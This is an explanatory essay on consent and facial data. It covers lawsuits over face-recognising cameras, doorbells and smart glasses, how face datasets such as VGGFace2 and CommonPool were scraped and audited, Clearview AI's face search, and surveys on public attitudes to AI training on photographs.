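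The shoppers' main problem was that they had no usable proof that the cameras had recorded anyone's face or turned it into data. The commissioners had found that the cameras did both, but Booth (2026), in *BC Court of Appeal*, explains that the judge treated their report as hearsay, so she could not rely on it as proof of the facts in it. She also set aside parts of the shoppers' expert evidence as speculative.

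The shoppers did not challenge the lower-court judge's finding that a class action was unsuitable, and that alone was enough to defeat their appeal. The appeal judges added that they saw no sign of any damage.

None of this settles whether Cadillac Fairview needed consent. The case failed because the shoppers could not prove what had happened to them, and it is hard to see how they could have done so alone. The cameras were out of sight, and the data was a mass of numbers without names, stored on another company's server. But the commissioners had the power to obtain a copy of that database.

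### Doorbells that recognise faces

The owner of a Google Nest camera can turn on "familiar face detection" and teach the camera to recognise friends and family. It can then notify the owner whether the person outside is familiar or a stranger. When no face is visible, it uses other clues, such as body size and clothing colour, according to the law firm Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026).

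The camera's face recognition software has to measure every face to tell friends from strangers. The owner can ask friends for permission beforehand, but can't ask a courier or a child walking past, because the camera measures a face before anyone knows whose it is. Google could make the intrusion much smaller by deleting strangers' measurements immediately, but it could not get their consent before measuring them.

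In late June 2026, Virginia residents filed a proposed class action against Google in a federal court in California. They claim that Nest cameras and doorbells scan the faces of passers-by and store "faceprints" without their consent (Law360, *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*). Another group sued on 9 July, also objecting to the storage of face data (Daily Journal, *Class action claims Google Nest cameras collect facial data without consent*, 2026). The court later combined three such cases, and the deadline for a new joint complaint is 19 October (Levine, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, 2026).

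Google does not offer the feature in Illinois, which requires written consent for face templates. Elsewhere it tells owners to check their local law before saving anyone's face. The July plaintiffs, who want to represent people across the country, therefore rely on older, more general laws. They include California's right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their name or likeness, and intrusion upon seclusion, which covers offensive prying into someone's private affairs.

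Neither claim fits easily, because Google has not put the plaintiffs' faces in an advertisement and a pavement is not a secluded place. The plaintiffs need a court to accept that storing the measurements of a face can be an intrusion even when looking at the face is not.

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, filed a similar case against Amazon over its Ring doorbells in Washington state on 8 June. He says Ring scanned visitors, delivery workers, neighbours and passers-by without their consent, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*.

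Ring does not offer its Familiar Faces feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. According to *Ring Lawsuit Claims 'Familiar Faces' Feature Violates 'Basic Notions' of Consumer Privacy*, Sigwalt takes this as a sign that the company knows about the privacy problem. It at least suggests that Ring knows where people could easily win a lawsuit against it. It also shows that strict laws can protect passers-by without anyone going to court, though only in places that have such laws.

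In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, two of their arguments are that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that general state laws can't support biometric claims that lawmakers never authorised.

The Canadian shoppers lost on a similar argument about proof. A passer-by cannot know whether a particular doorbell had the feature switched on, while Amazon could find out far more easily. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand company records that might show whether it was on.

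Amazon also argues that most states have had years to copy the Illinois law and have not, so a judge may hesitate to do it for them. But general privacy laws exist partly to deal with intrusions that lawmakers did not foresee.

### Glasses that film

Smart glasses have a camera in the frame, so the wearer can film anyone they look at without holding up a phone. Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on during recording. A bystander who notices the light and knows what it means can tell that the wearer is filming, but not whether the video will stay on the wearer's phone or go to Meta.

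A bystander filmed by a wearable camera can only ask the wearer, who may not know what the company does with the video. The Duke posters did better, since they explained the research and told people how to get their data erased.

Dozens of consumers are suing Meta, accusing it of secretly storing private videos from the glasses to train AI models. In September 2026 they added claims for bystanders who never agreed to be recorded, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. The wearers bought the glasses and could at least have read Meta's terms, whereas the bystanders had no dealings with the company.

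A brighter light would make it easier for bystanders to notice they are being filmed, but would give them little more choice about it. Someone who dislikes being filmed can leave a café, but not a moving train. The company has more control than the bystander, because it can decide not to train on wearers' videos, or can remove strangers from them first. Sony removed strangers from its photographs, but doing the same for hours of video from every pair of glasses would be far more expensive.

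## How pictures of people are scraped from websites and search engines

Someone who films passers-by has to put a camera where they are, whereas scraping takes only a program and a list of things to fetch. Scraping can also collect pictures that other people took years ago. Some developers scrape pictures to build training datasets, which they may then share. Others build face search engines, which store each picture with its web address so that customers can find the same person again.

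### Starting from a list of names

Most pictures on the web lack the labels needed to train a face recognition model. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), which introduced the CASIA-WebFace dataset, calls collecting random faces and labelling them "nearly an impossible mission". The CASIA-WebFace team instead started with the names of celebrities on the film site IMDb and copied the photographs from each one's page, which gave them 903,304 images of 38,423 people before they cut the collection down. The list covered people born between 1940 and 2014, so it could include small children.

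A search engine supplies many more pictures than a film site. In *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), Guo, Zhang and colleagues published 10 million web images that Microsoft had gathered to help software recognise a million celebrities. They took the 100,000 most popular names from a list of a million and used search engines to find about 100 images of each person, according to *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (2018), a study of labelling errors in face datasets.

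To build *VGGFace2*, Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017) at the University of Oxford began with 500,000 public figures from Freebase, an online database of facts, and downloaded 100 pictures for each name from Google Image Search. Workers kept a name only if about 90 of its 100 pictures showed the same person. After three months, 9,244 names were left. For each of these, the team downloaded another 1,000 pictures, plus 200 with "sideview" added to the name and 200 with "very young". Software and workers then removed duplicates, pictures of other people and pictures without faces, which left 3.31 million images of 9,131 people.

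Choosing the names alone required downloading 50 million pictures, about 15 times as many as the finished set contains. A name was rejected when Google returned pictures of different people, so the discarded pictures probably included many private individuals who shared a name with somebody famous. The search for "very young" presumably also turned up childhood photographs, which the people in them had no say in publishing.

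For *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used software instead of people to check the images they collected. They searched Google for four million names and downloaded about 265 million images. The software turned each face into 512 numbers, grouped similar faces under each name and kept only the largest group. This left 42 million faces of two million people, with an estimated error rate below 10%. At a rate of 5%, about two million faces would have the wrong label.

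Zhu and colleagues call everyone on their list a celebrity, but three million of the names came from IMDb, which also lists film crews and people who once had a small part. The software measured all 260 million faces it found, including those the team later discarded.

### From famous people to anyone on the web

Models that generate images or match pictures with text need pictures paired with descriptions rather than names. The web has billions of these descriptions as alt-text, which web pages attach to images mainly for blind people whose software reads pages aloud. A program can copy a picture and its alt-text together, so nobody has to draw up a list of names or check labels. As a result, the dataset can include anyone whose picture has alt-text, not only famous people.

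LAION-5B, a dataset from a German nonprofit, contains more than five billion pairs of images and text. The image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen were trained on parts of it. DataComp CommonPool followed in April 2023 and is more than twice as large. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for a competition in which entrants try to pick the most useful part of the data, using the same training code and computing budget.

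Gadre and colleagues got their image addresses from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web and lets anyone download the result. They extracted the address of every image that had alt-text from its files for 2014 to November 2022 and put the list in random order. They downloaded images between December 2022 and March 2023.

| Stage | Pairs of image and caption |
|---|---|
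| Found in Common Crawl's files | 88 billion |
| Attempted downloads | 40 billion |
| Successful downloads | 16.8 billion |
| Left after filtering out sexual images and abusive text | 13.6 billion |
| Left after removing copies of the competition's test images | 13.1 billion |
| Chosen at random for CommonPool | 12.8 billion |

None of these filters removed a picture because it showed a private person. Gadre and colleagues say they did not notify the people pictured and accept that some images may have gone online without those people's consent. They removed a duplicate only when both the web address and the caption matched, so someone whose picture was on five websites had five chances of ending up in CommonPool.

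### Why every user scrapes the web again

Gadre and colleagues published a table instead of the pictures. Each row has an image's web address, its caption and some measurements. To get the dataset, a user runs a program that visits every address and copies whatever is there.

VGG-Face, an older collection from Oxford, similarly came out as a list of 2.6 million web addresses. *Face Clustering* (2017) describes an attempt to download it that recovered only 2.2 million images, some of them placeholders that websites showed for missing pictures.

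Gadre and colleagues say they don't hand out the pictures because the collection is too big to archive and copies could spread harmful material. Publishing only the pictures' web addresses also lets a dataset's makers say that they hold none of the pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of its developers replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the team was "not hosting any of these images".

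But the table gave other people's programs the locations of the records. When Hong and colleagues wrote, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Many of those downloads were probably of a small version or of the table alone, so there were far fewer full crawls than downloads.

For the person pictured, one advantage of a table of addresses over a folder of images is that once a picture disappears from a website, later users cannot get it from that address. When Hong and colleagues ran the program in April 2025, 21.4% of the addresses in their sample failed. Of these failures, 35.4% were dead links, and in another 19% the website refused access. Some of the refused pictures still opened in an ordinary browser, so those websites had apparently blocked the program on purpose. By default, the program ignores robots.txt,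 the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access.

Removing a picture from a website does not delete the copies that earlier users of a dataset already have. One website that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million images, now shows a login page. The caption stays in the dataset's table after the picture is removed, and other websites may have copies of the picture. Hong and colleagues found a military document showing a social security number on an image-hosting site, and traced it to a social media account in that person's name. Deleting the original post would not have removed the copy on the image-hosting site.

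### Blurring that users can turn off

Gadre and colleagues tried to protect people by blurring their faces. They ran a free face detector, SCRFD, over the images and recorded in the table where each face was. The pictures are still unblurred on their original websites, so the program automatically blurs the faces on the user's computer after the download. The user can turn this off in the settings.

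The recorded positions also make it easier to collect faces. A collector can select the rows that list a face, download only those pictures and cut the faces out, instead of downloading and searching all 12.8 billion images, most of which show nobody. Hong and colleagues point out that the curators made this possible inadvertently.

The detector also misses faces. In a test on 3,293 random images, Gadre and colleagues found that it caught 90.53% of them. At that rate, it would miss about 95 million faces in every billion. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, caught 93.75%.

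The test scored whole images, and an image passed only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it. So in a billion images with faces, about 95 million would have at least one unblurred face. Rekognition found faces in about a fifth of a random sample from CommonPool. If that is close to the true share, roughly 240 million of CommonPool's images have a face that the blurring missed.

To reduce computation, the team shrank every image to 224 pixels a side before looking for faces. This probably made small faces in the background harder to find.

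### What the audit found

Hong and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers mostly at the University of Washington, looked for the personal information that remained in CommonPool. They downloaded its smallest official version, a random sample of 12.8 million rows, with the download program's default settings. The sample contains one row in a thousand, so they could multiply their counts by a thousand to estimate totals for the whole collection.

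To check for faces that SCRFD had missed, the researchers ran a second detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images from CommonPool. Rekognition reported a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at each of these and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 showed no face. A rate of 854 in 100,000 comes to about 109 million images of real people in all of CommonPool whose faces SCRFD missed. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers put the figure between 100 and 119 million.

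This is a minimum because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed, as well as about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some faces but fewer than Rekognition did. It is therefore compatible with the estimate of 240 million from the curators' own test.

Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, which is usually too small to identify anyone, so it does not follow that 100 million people are recognisable. But many others were clear. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name, 155 with a location, and 48 showed a child who was unmistakably under 13. Scaling up from those 48 gives about six million unblurred pictures of children, though the estimate is rough because the count is so small.

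To find résumés, the team searched the text inside the images for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". The search found 3,770 images. Of the 3,634 still available, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The team then looked for each person online and counted a résumé only if a public profile or news article matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. They confirmed 168, which scales up to 168,000, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The usually quoted figure of at least 136,000 is the bottom of that range.

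The true number is probably higher, since the search used English words and left out anyone without a public profile. If all 805 were real, the total would be about 800,000, but some may be samples with invented details.

Most of the confirmed résumés gave contact details such as a phone number or email address, and some disclosed a disability, criminal record, religion or passport number. Some also gave information about other people, such as referees' phone numbers and children's birth dates. The job-seekers chose to show their résumés to employers, but the referees and children may never have known about the résumés.

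The résumés' owners probably did not put most of these images online themselves. Of the 168 images, 134 came from three addresses belonging to Pinterest, the document-sharing site SlideShare and Microsoft's search engine Bing. Pictures on these sites are often copied from elsewhere.

The team also found pictures of credit cards and passports, and one of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. That picture may have come from a news article, but parents who agreed to an article would not necessarily have agreed to their child's picture being in a training dataset.

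Many photographs contain hidden data from the camera, and CommonPool's program saves it along with the picture. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. Hong and colleagues checked 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. At that rate, CommonPool links to about 29 million pictures that reveal exactly where someone took them.

### Why ethics boards seldom stepped in

University ethics boards have mostly treated scraping as not needing review. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, trace this to the narrow definition of research on human subjects, under which existing public data counts as minimal risk. The boards' rules grew out of medical research, where the main danger came from what researchers did to people in person.

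*LAION-5B* (2022) reports that the team asked the University of Washington's human subjects office whether the project needed approval. The office said it did not, because the team did not intervene with the people pictured and the data was public. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also found no serious ethical issues. Gadre and colleagues later cited both decisions when they acknowledged that CommonPool had not had a formal ethics review. They argued that they had taken stricter precautions than LAION, which is true, but nobody outside the project checked whether those precautions were enough.

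If the same researchers had invited 50 people to a laboratory and photographed them, they would normally have needed a board's approval and signed consent forms. As in the Colorado study, whether researchers have contact with people matters more under these rules than how many pictures they collect or how revealing the pictures are.

The exemption even covered the audit by Hong and colleagues. Their own board decided that the work did not involve human subjects, although the researchers read strangers' résumés and looked at their passports. They chose to store the images on a secure server and to change details in the examples they published so that nobody could trace them.

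An exemption for public data makes sense for a historian reading old newspapers, since the reading discloses little that the newspapers haven't already. Building a dataset can disclose much more, because it takes a picture that few people would have seen, adds a caption and perhaps a location, and distributes it to thousands of strangers. Andrews and colleagues note that pieces of data that seem harmless separately can cause harm when combined.

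Ethics review of every scraped dataset would not solve the whole problem. Ethics boards in the United States may not weigh a study's wider social consequences, such as whether police will later use a face recognition model that the study helped train. Federal rules also mainly cover research that the government funds or carries out, so most companies that scrape pictures with their own money don't need a board's approval.

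### The case for scraping

Developers defend scraping mainly by pointing to the number and variety of images it provides. Zhu and colleagues describe a "data gap" between universities and companies: Google had trained a face model on 200 million images of eight million people, and Facebook had used 500 million images of ten million. No university could photograph that many people. Web pictures are also more varied than studio ones, and Zhu and colleagues report that their set includes people from more than 200 countries and regions and 500 professions.

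Scraping also avoids some problems of photographing people directly. People don't have to travel to a studio, and a need for money doesn't push them to sign a consent form. Asking everyone in CommonPool for permission would require identifying them and finding their contact details, which could be more intrusive than copying their pictures.

Gadre and colleagues' own results weaken the argument from scale. They trained their best model on 1.4 billion pairs selected from CommonPool by strict criteria. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, it was 6.9 percentage points more accurate than a model trained on the whole pool. They still needed a large pool to select from, so this does not show that a small collection would have been enough.

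Many models do not need recognisable faces. In one comparison, blurring the faces lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 28.7% to 28.2%, and in another from 20.9% to 19.6%. Gadre and colleagues warn that blurring would probably harm image generators more, because they have to draw faces. Face recognition cannot work without faces, so the argument that developers need real ones is strongest there. Face recognition is also the use that people have most reason to object to.

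Scraped pictures vary in lighting and pose, but less in the people they show. Cao and colleagues concede that the ethnic balance of VGGFace2 depends on who becomes famous. Hong and colleagues found that most of the celebrities named in their CommonPool sample came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

Avoiding contact with the people pictured protects them from pressure to take part, but it also takes away their chance to refuse. Andrews and colleagues report the view that consent is a person's last line of defence against uses that go against their interests. They add that researchers who never speak to the people pictured cannot fully understand what might harm them. People who don't know they are in a dataset also cannot withdraw from it.

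The difficulty of asking billions of people for consent explains why nobody asked, but not why Gadre and colleagues kept the pictures. The face detector SCRFD had already marked the images with faces, about a quarter of the total, so they could have deleted those rows instead of publishing the positions of the faces. Models trained on the dataset would then have learned less about people, and the faces SCRFD missed would have stayed in. But CommonPool would still have had more than nine billion images, and its table would not have shown collectors where to find billions of faces.

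The best argument for releasing such datasets is that outsiders can check them. Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because it is public, whereas companies often do not reveal what they train on. But the makers of a public dataset cannot control who uses it. Gadre and colleagues intended CommonPool for research and warned against using it in products, yet they published the table under a licence that allows commercial use. Controlled access, like Sony's for FHIBE, could have let auditors examine the table without opening it to everyone.

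### Looking someone up by their face

A developer who trains a model can delete the pictures after training, but a face search engine has to keep them, or at least links to them, because it sells searches that find them again. The best-known company of this kind is Clearview AI, based in New York.

The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), describes how Clearview's product works. The company's programs copy photographs from public websites, including social media. Software measures the faces and turns them into "facial vectors", the company's version of face templates. A customer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. The software measures that face, looks for matching vectors and returns the other photographs of the person in Clearview's database, with links to the pages where the company found them.

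Collecting faces for VGGFace2 required knowing each person's name first. A Clearview customer can start with only a face and follow the links to web pages, which usually give the person's name, so the database itself does not need to contain names.

The court notes that, depending on what is on those pages, a search can reveal someone's identity, personal relationships, and political and religious affiliations. The guest in the wedding photograph may have no social media accounts, but if the friend's post is public and Clearview has copied it, a search for the guest's face could lead to the couple's names, the place of worship and the other guests. A picture from a protest or a support group could reveal something more sensitive, even if the person never wrote about it online.

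Clearview's collection grew from 40 billion images in November 2023 to 50 billion by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, which also reports that police searches had doubled within a year to two million. Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now gives a figure of more than 70 billion images. That is more than eight for every person alive, though the collection surely has many pictures of some people and none of others.

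Clearview AI's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. People suing Clearview say it also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. It now serves only government agencies and their contractors. US Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement with the company in February 2026, according to ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI*, a digest of trade news.

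A search can also lead to the wrong person. ID Tech Wire mentions a case in which some results showed a different man and his family, and Homeland Security's internal databases then linked those pictures to the person under investigation. Such an error also affects the stranger, whose family photographs are now in a government file under someone else's name.

In September 2026, news emerged of a Clearview prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*). It can look for possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts, according to Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Until now, an officer has had to open the links and read the pages, which takes time but also gives the officer a chance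 to notice that the pictures show someone else. If software does the reading, a wrong match could produce a detailed and convincing file on the wrong person before anyone has looked at the photographs.

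## What the people pictured expect

A common defence of scraping is that people who post pictures publicly have in effect agreed to let others use them. This defence relies on implied consent, which people give through their actions. People often consent this way, as when a patient rolls up a sleeve for a nurse to give an injection.

### The argument that posting is agreeing

Photo sites and social networks let users choose who sees a picture. Someone who chooses "everyone" instead of "friends" lets any stranger look at the picture, save it or describe it to someone else without asking. Image search could not exist if search engines needed signed permission for every picture they copy. They have copied public pictures for decades, and many people who post pictures want strangers to find them that way.

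Defenders of scraping can add that AI training intrudes less on a person than a nosy stranger does. A stranger may recognise the person and gossip, whereas training uses the picture to adjust a model very slightly, usually without anyone looking at it. Most people have heard that companies train AI on public posts, so those who keep posting publicly seem to accept it.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany accepted some of this reasoning when it refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court thought users could expect AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, the day Facebook told them about its plans. The court also thought it less serious if a model later reproduced posts that anyone could already see. Meta had removed direct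 identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and had let people object before the training began.

The court did not find that users had consented. Meta relied on legitimate interests, a ground in the GDPR for using personal data without consent when the company's interest outweighs the person's rights. The implied-consent argument also depends on people being able to foresee this use, but it requires that they accepted it too. People in a crowded station expect pickpockets but haven't agreed to be robbed. If expecting a use were the same as accepting it, a company could get everyone's consent by announcing its plans.

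The safeguards also work less well for photographs than for text. Removing the name from a photograph leaves the face.

### When someone else posted the picture

Uploading a photograph does not necessarily show that the people in it consent, because the uploader may not be one of them. Rolling up a sleeve for an injection does count as consent, because the arm belongs to the person offering it.

In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to reduce bias. It contained annotations of a million faces in pictures from YFCC-100M, a large collection of openly licensed Flickr photographs, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on the site Exposing.ai. IBM had not asked the people pictured, or even the photographers, for permission.

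Some of the photographers were "surprised and disconcerted" when NBC News told them in March 2019 that IBM had recorded the facial geometry and skin tone of people in their pictures, according to NBC's report, quoted in an article from Santa Clara University. One of them, Greg Peverill-Conti, who had taken more than 700 of the pictures, said none of the people in them "had any idea their images were being used in this way", according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*.

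The Flickr photographers had at least chosen a licence that allowed reuse, but they disagreed about what it allowed. Many had never imagined this kind of reuse, as Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) points out. Some were glad that their work might make AI more accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*.

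IBM replied that the project was for research, that only verified researchers could get the data, and that anyone could opt out. But IBM had not published a list of the pictures, so NBC built a search tool for Flickr users. Photographers who found their work had to email IBM a link to each picture they wanted removed. IBM deleted four of the more than a thousand pictures that one person asked it to remove.

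The people pictured had even less chance of opting out. NBC's tool was for Flickr account holders, and Exposing.ai's search tool also matches usernames, as Scheuerman and colleagues note. Someone in a picture would first have to know the photographer's username. This may explain why the complaints that reached the press came from photographers.

A defender of IBM could say, perhaps fairly, that the photographers should have asked their subjects before posting, but that doesn't mean the subjects agreed to anything.

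### When the terms or the technology changed later

Meta trains its AI on all public information on users' profiles, including posts and photographs from past years, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). The Cologne court's point about expectations applies only to what people posted after Facebook announced the training in June 2024. Someone who posted a holiday picture in 2012 could not have foreseen this use. For older pictures, Meta's case depends more on users' chance to object, which helps only those who noticed it in time.

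Meta says it uses only content posted by adults, but this doesn't restrict the age of the people pictured, so a parent's public picture of a toddler could still be included.

Companies sometimes break their own terms. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, and Clarifai trained face recognition models on them. The US consumer protection regulator, the FTC, alleged that sharing the photographs broke OkCupid's privacy promises. Clarifai told the US government in April 2026 that it had deleted them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The users had posted their pictures to attract dates, and treating that as consent to face recognition would ignore what the site had told them about how it would use their information.

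In other cases, people shared their pictures before anyone had thought of the later use, so nobody broke a promise about it. Meredith Whittaker, then co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, told NBC that the internet was a different place when people agreed to share the pictures that IBM later used.

Software that turns a snapshot into a face template extracts something most people in 2005 did not know a snapshot contained. Defenders of scraping can reply that nobody who publishes something can foresee every use of it. A novelist, for example, cannot forbid a kind of criticism invented later. But those critics still only read the book, as the novelist expected readers to do.

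People who post pictures online are becoming more aware of how others might use them. Someone who posts a picture in late 2026 has probably heard of AI training and face recognition, but may still not know which companies will copy the picture or why.

### When the picture shows a child

Young children cannot give informed consent, so an adult has to decide for them. The argument that posting a picture implies consent to its use might still work if a child's parents had posted it, because parents make many decisions for their children.

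In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children through LAION-5B. One showed a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the file's embedded data gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital where the baby was born nine years earlier. The following month, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 pictures. One showed two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, with a caption that gave their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth. The organisation found no information about the boys elsewhere online.

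Many of these pictures probably had a very small audience. Fortune (2024) reported that Hye Jung Han, who led the research, thought it very likely that the uploaders had only wanted to share them with family and friends. Schools had posted some of the Australian pictures, and photographers hired by families had posted others. Parents who let a preschool put a picture on its website have agreed to much less than letting anyone use it for any purpose.

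One of the Australian pictures came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The person who posted the video had set it to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results. Anyone who infers consent from posting is relying on people's choice of settings, so they ought to treat this choice as a refusal.

Human Rights Watch looked at fewer than 0.0001% of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries for each country, or fewer than about 5,850 images. It calls its totals a likely undercount, and they surely are. But the totals can't be scaled up to estimate how many children are in the dataset, because the organisation does not describe its samples as random.

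Human Rights Watch's evidence of harm is more indirect. At least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne reported that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them from their social media pictures. Those pictures came straight from the girls' profiles, so removing the girls' pictures from LAION-5B would not have prevented this. Human Rights Watch argues that training on pictures of real children makes such tools better at producing realistic images of any child. That is plausible, but these cases do not show how much the photographs in LAION-5B contributed.

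LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, confirmed that the children's pictures were in it and promised to remove them, but disputed that models could reproduce them exactly. It also said the best protection was for children and their guardians to take the pictures off the web. A family can hardly remove a picture it does not know about, or one on a school's website, though LAION is right that deleting a link leaves the picture online for the next collector. By September 2024, LAION had removed some of the pictures, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024).

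Canada's privacy commissioner has since taken nearly the opposite view of who is responsible. In its *Children's privacy code* (2026), published on 20 October, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada says that children and families should not have to protect privacy on their own. Under the code, organisations should get separate, opt-in consent for each use of a child's information that is not needed to provide the service, keep children's profiles private by default, and let children and parents withdraw consent at any time.

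The Code also ties consent to age. Parents consent for children up to 12, and from the age of six the child should get an explanation too. From 13, young people generally decide for themselves, according to *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026), a privacy lawyer's post on Canadian Privacy Law Blog. The post stresses that the Code only sets out how the commissioner interprets the existing law, and that courts may disagree.

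The Code should reduce the number of children's pictures that scrapers can reach, because children's profiles will be private by default. It will probably do less for a toddler pictured on a parent's blog, since it mainly covers services that children use, and a company that copies the blog offers the toddler no service. It also doesn't solve the problem that a parent's decision can still affect a child after the parent's authority ends, since a collector may have copied a teenager's baby pictures long before the teenager was old enough to refuse.

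### Following one picture through two uses

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, argues that every setting, such as a clinic, a school or a party, has norms about how information should be shared. Under her theory of contextual integrity, sharing information against those norms breaches privacy, even if the information was never secret. She therefore rejects the argument that pictures are either private or public, and that public ones are available for any use.

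Nissenbaum describes a movement of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it moves. These five details can describe both the friend posting the wedding guest's picture and a company later copying it for a face search engine.

| | The friend posts the picture | A company copies it for face search |
|---|---|---|
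| **Sender** | The friend | The photo site, whose computers answer the company's program |
| **Recipient** | Other guests, relatives and the odd stranger | The company and its customers |
| **Subject** | The guest | The guest |
| **Type of information** | How the guest looked at a party | Measurements that can identify the guest in other pictures |
| **Condition** | People will look at it to remember or hear about the day | None that the guest or the friend set |

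The picture and the guest stay the same, but everything else changes. A stranger could already see the picture, but that defense of the company addresses only who receives it, and even there a curious stranger is different from a company that sells searches.

Nissenbaum's theory permits some reuse. Many people joined Flickr to let strangers reuse their work, so a blogger who uses a landscape photo and credits the photographer is following the site's norms. Nissenbaum also accepts that a new use can be better than the old custom if it serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it. Without this exception, her theory would rule out almost anything new.

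The theory's weak point is that people disagree about norms. IBM's researchers could have said, correctly, that studying openly licensed pictures was already normal among researchers. The people in the pictures belonged to a different group with different norms, and the theory does not by itself settle whose norms should count. There is a good case for giving more weight to the subjects' norms, since the subjects bear most of the risk and had no part in forming the researchers' customs.

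Norms can also change because companies ignore them. If scraping continues long enough, people may come to see it as normal, and an argument that relies only on current norms would lose its force.

### What people say when asked

If Nissenbaum is right, people should accept the same information going to some recipients and object when it goes to others. A 2026 survey of 1,504 Australian adults by the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, fits this well. It asked how comfortable people were with organisations identifying someone by comparing their face or other biometric data against many records. It found that 57% were comfortable with police doing this to protect public safety, 11% with shops doing it to recommend products to customers, and 9% with shopping centres doing it to target advertisements.

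The last figure was 17% in 2023. Over the same period, the share who were uncomfortable with software estimating traits such as age or sex rose from 38% to 51%. Both trends are evidence against the idea that people get used to a technology as it spreads. But the share who were comfortable using biometric data on personal devices, such as to unlock a phone, rose from 39% in 2020 to 61% in 2026. Phone owners choose that use and benefit from it directly, so people seem to grow more comfortable with a familiar technology only in some settings.

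Americans also judge face recognition partly by who uses it. Morning Consult (2025) polled 2,202 registered US voters in August 2025 and found that 37% approved of social media companies using it. Government uses got the most approval.

The OAIC asked about organisations training AI on personal information that people gave them for a service that has since ended. Of those surveyed, 71% called this unacceptable, including 45% who called it very unacceptable. Opposition was stronger among people aged 65 and over (81%) and weaker among those who speak a language other than English at home (59%). Asked more broadly about using personal information to train AI, 93% called it unfair and unreasonable. The 22-point gap between two similar questions suggests that such percentages depend a good deal on the wording.

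People who work on AI are less opposed than the public to training without consent, but most still object. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against it and 4% were in favour. Among those who work on AI, 64% were against it and 31% were in favour.

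This is weaker evidence than the Australian survey. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people fill in each other's surveys, so the sample does not represent any country. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to answer. The gap between the two groups is probably real because it is so wide, but its exact size is uncertain. Loakman and Lin suggest that professionals may find licensing a burden and earn more if they can develop products faster.

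None of these questions was about a photograph that someone else posted. Loakman and Lin asked about copyright holders, so respondents could have agreed out of sympathy for illustrators without thinking of the people pictured. Scheuerman and colleagues found in 2023 that few researchers had asked the public about using its data for computer vision. Earlier studies, mostly of tweets and other text, found that people were largely unaware that researchers used their posts. Once told, they judged this use by the type of data, the purpose and who was collecting it. People would probably judge the use of their pictures similarly, and perhaps more strictly because a face is harder to change than a username, but this is a guess.

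### What people do

People's behaviour does not match these answers well. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90% of the members of the public opposed training chatbots on text from the web without consent, but more than half used chatbots, whose makers train them largely on such text. At least four in ten therefore did both. Many people also still post pictures publicly.

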